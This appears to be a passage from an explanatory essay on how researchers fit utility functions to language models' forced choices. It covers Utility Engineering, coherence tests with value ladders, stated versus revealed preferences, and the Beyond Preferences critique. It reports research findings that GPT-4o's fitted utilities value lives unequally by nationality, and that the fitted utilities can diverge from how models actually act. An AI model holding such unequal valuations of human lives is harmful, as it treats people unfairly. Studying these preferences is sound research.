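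One can put the same kind of question to the trained model. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, made 23 language models choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They asked each question in both orders and gave every outcome a utility with an average μ and a variance σ². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

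where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the difference into a probability between 0 and 1.

This formula fitted the preferences of larger models better. Their preferences among three outcomes were circular (A over B, B over C, and C over A) less than 1% of the time, compared with 25% for random answers. The utilities they gave to lotteries were also closer to the expected utilities of the prizes. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

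Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o traded about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues calculated such exchange rates by fitting utilities of the form a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. On this curve, an increase from 10 lives to 20 adds as much utility as an increase from 10 million to 20 million. A utilitarian would use a straight line with the same slope for every country, so a model can have a well-fitting utility function and still be far from utilitarian.

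The method may also make models look more coherent than they are. The instructions allow only "A" or "B", so a model can't say that two outcomes are incomparable. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) applies a harder test using "value ladders", each made up of a statement, three worse versions of it and three better ones. As the statement improves, a coherent model should choose it over fixed alternatives more often. Across 100 ladders, models were less coherent than earlier work suggested, and reasoning mattered more for coherence than model size did.

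Utilities fitted to a model's choices may also fail to match its behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the forced choices with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit. Yet it reports a gap between these utilities and what the models do. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain outcomes. These preferences predicted later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. An inspector who wants to know what a model will do should therefore watch it act as well as ask it to choose between descriptions.

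### Are preferences the right target?

Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that better ways of adding up preferences would still aim at the wrong thing. A recorded preference shows which option someone chose, but not why. An annotator may choose a comforting medical answer over a blunt one because it is kinder, or because she didn't notice that it is false. The four also doubt, as Thornley does, that rational agents must maximise expected utility, and they suspect that some values can't be measured on a common scale.

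"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. For example, a student may prefer a tutoring program that does her homework, but a good tutor would give her a hint, even if most students voted for the answers.

A preference utilitarian can reply that the machine should satisfy the student's considered preference, which is to learn. This reply works well for the tutor, but someone has to decide which preferences count as considered. Armstrong and Mindermann's result about the smoker shows that we can't determine this from behaviour alone. The standards of a good tutor are one possible source of an answer.

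Halpern and colleagues raise a different difficulty with training models on a written list of principles, as some companies already do. People disagree about principles too, so someone must combine their views and decide what happens when two principles conflict. Zhi-Xuan and co-authors can answer that negotiation differs from addition, because the 40% who care strongly about answer B could refuse a standard that ignores them. The parties might agree that a chatbot should ask each user which kind of answer they want, and then nobody has to weigh A's supporters against B's. But a heart can go to only one patient, so any negotiated standard for allocating hearts must still settle how much one patient's gain counts against another's loss.
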